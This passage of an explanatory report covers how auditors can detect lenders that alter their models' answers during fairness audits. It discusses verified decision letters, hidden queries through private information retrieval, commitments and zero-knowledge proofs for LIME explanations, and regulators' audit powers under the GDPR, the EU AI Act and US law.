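If the firm recognises half of the verified cases, the probabilities fall to 39% and 78%. Auditors therefore need to keep these cases secret and make them look ordinary.

For the example lender's 1,000 applicants, 2% is 20 answers. Each answer changes one group's approval rate by 0.2 points, so 20 could change the measured approval gap by at most 4 points, for example from 15 to 11. An auditor can also work backwards, deciding how large a distortion would matter and then collecting enough letters to detect it, though finding the applicants takes the most effort.

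Real outcomes, such as whether someone repaid a loan, are easier to find in some fields but provide a weaker check. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who compares a firm's answers with a private set of known outcomes and becomes suspicious if there are too many errors. The data must stay private because, as the paper proves, a firm that knows what the auditor expects can always appear both fair and honest.

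They tested the method on US census data about employment and on photos of celebrities. Firms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups before the check flagged them. When the researchers increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the difference a firm could hide fell to zero in the easiest task, recognising smiles. In the other three cases they plotted, a firm could still hide some of the difference at 5,000 queries.

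Even an honest firm's model makes mistakes, so an auditor who checks its answers against outcomes must tolerate some errors. If only applicants with a long history repay, the example lender's real decisions are wrong for 37.5% of applicants, and a check against repayment would have to allow at least that many errors. A check against decision letters can treat a single confirmed mismatch as a problem. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the outcome check has no power if the auditor's own data show no gap between the groups. There is no gap in the lender example, since half of each group would repay.

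### Hiding which queries count

Godinot and colleagues make altered answers easier to detect by preventing the firm from learning which answers the auditor will use. Their method uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching a record from a database without revealing which one.

1. The firm and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The firm runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
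3. The auditor secretly retrieves the answers for a random sample, which includes some verified cases.
4. The auditor calculates the approval gap and checks the verified answers.

To be confident of passing, a firm would have to alter answers throughout the candidate set, which makes a verified case more likely to expose the changes. Sampling also benefits the firm, because the auditor learns only the answers in the sample.

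The researchers trained models on three datasets and calculated the chance of catching a firm that hides half of its approval gap. The table gives results for 50 verified answers. The auditor uses the same number of answers in both kinds of audit.

| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 20% | 36% |
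| Credit card default, marital status | 8% | 15% |
| Hate speech online, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These percentages are calculated from the detection formula, not observed in audits of real firms. Hiding the queries often nearly doubled the chance of detection, but that helps little when the initial chance is tiny. The hate speech data had a small gap to hide and a very small minority group, so a few answers were enough to change the result. More verified answers and a better balance between groups would help detection.

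The computing overhead is low. Retrieving an answer took about a millisecond from a small database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The firm has to run its model on more cases than the auditor will use. The candidate set also has to represent the firm's real customers, or good audit results may not apply to them.

### Commitments and cryptographic proofs

A commitment is a short code that binds a firm to one version of a file without revealing the contents. If a lender publishes a commitment to its model before an audit, it can't later substitute another model without the auditor noticing. But the commitment alone doesn't show that the lender used that model for a particular decision.

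A zero-knowledge proof can fill this gap, because it shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for LIME, designed in direct response to Bordt and colleagues. The firm commits to its model's weights and fixes LIME's settings. Each applicant then receives a decision, an explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that LIME uses, so the firm can't pick a convenient sample.

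The tests used neural networks, three standard datasets and a server with 64 processors. A proof took up to 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes. At that speed, proofs for the example lender's 625 refusals would take up to 16 hours to produce, which is acceptable for decisions that people expect to wait for.

The proof guarantees that the lender ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME was a good choice. For the example refusal, a small change in LIME's width reverses the ranking of income and history, and the lender could produce a valid proof for either ranking. A regulator or independent expert should therefore set the width. The proof also can't show that the applicant's record is correct or that the model treats groups fairly.

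Godinot and colleagues list other systems that prove facts about fairness, including one that covers decision-tree training and one that certifies a model's fairness on the data it receives in use. These systems require the firm's cooperation and can need a lot of computing power. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that cryptographic methods have not yet been adopted.

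### What regulators can demand

Regulators can compel firms to provide evidence that private auditors have to request. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can audit a firm, order it to hand over information, and inspect its premises and data-processing equipment, subject to national procedures.

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documents and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, as far as their work requires it. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. For credit scoring by banks, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The date these powers start to apply to credit scoring depends on the timetable for the high-risk rules.

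In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can examine banks with over $10 billion in assets and some other lenders, and can require them to produce records. Under the Fair Housing Act, investigators can send matched testers who pose as customers, but this doesn't give them access to a model. Stewart would add the proposed right to test decisions to these US frameworks and to GDPR investigations. Individuals can demand documents only after they have started a lawsuit.

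None of these provisions specifically requires commitments, hidden queries or cryptographic proofs. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, regulators currently have to tell firms about an audit in advance. A regulator can still collect decision letters before giving notice and later compare them with the firm's answers.

Outcomes alone are sometimes enough for enforcement. According to Stewart, the US employment regulator won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after patterns in the company's hiring decisions showed that its software filtered out applicants over 55. All six cases against online platforms in Stewart's study failed despite full scrutiny of the algorithms, because US law shields platforms from liability. The 2026 change to Regulation B similarly limits what a federal examiner can do about an approval gap alone, however precisely it is measured.
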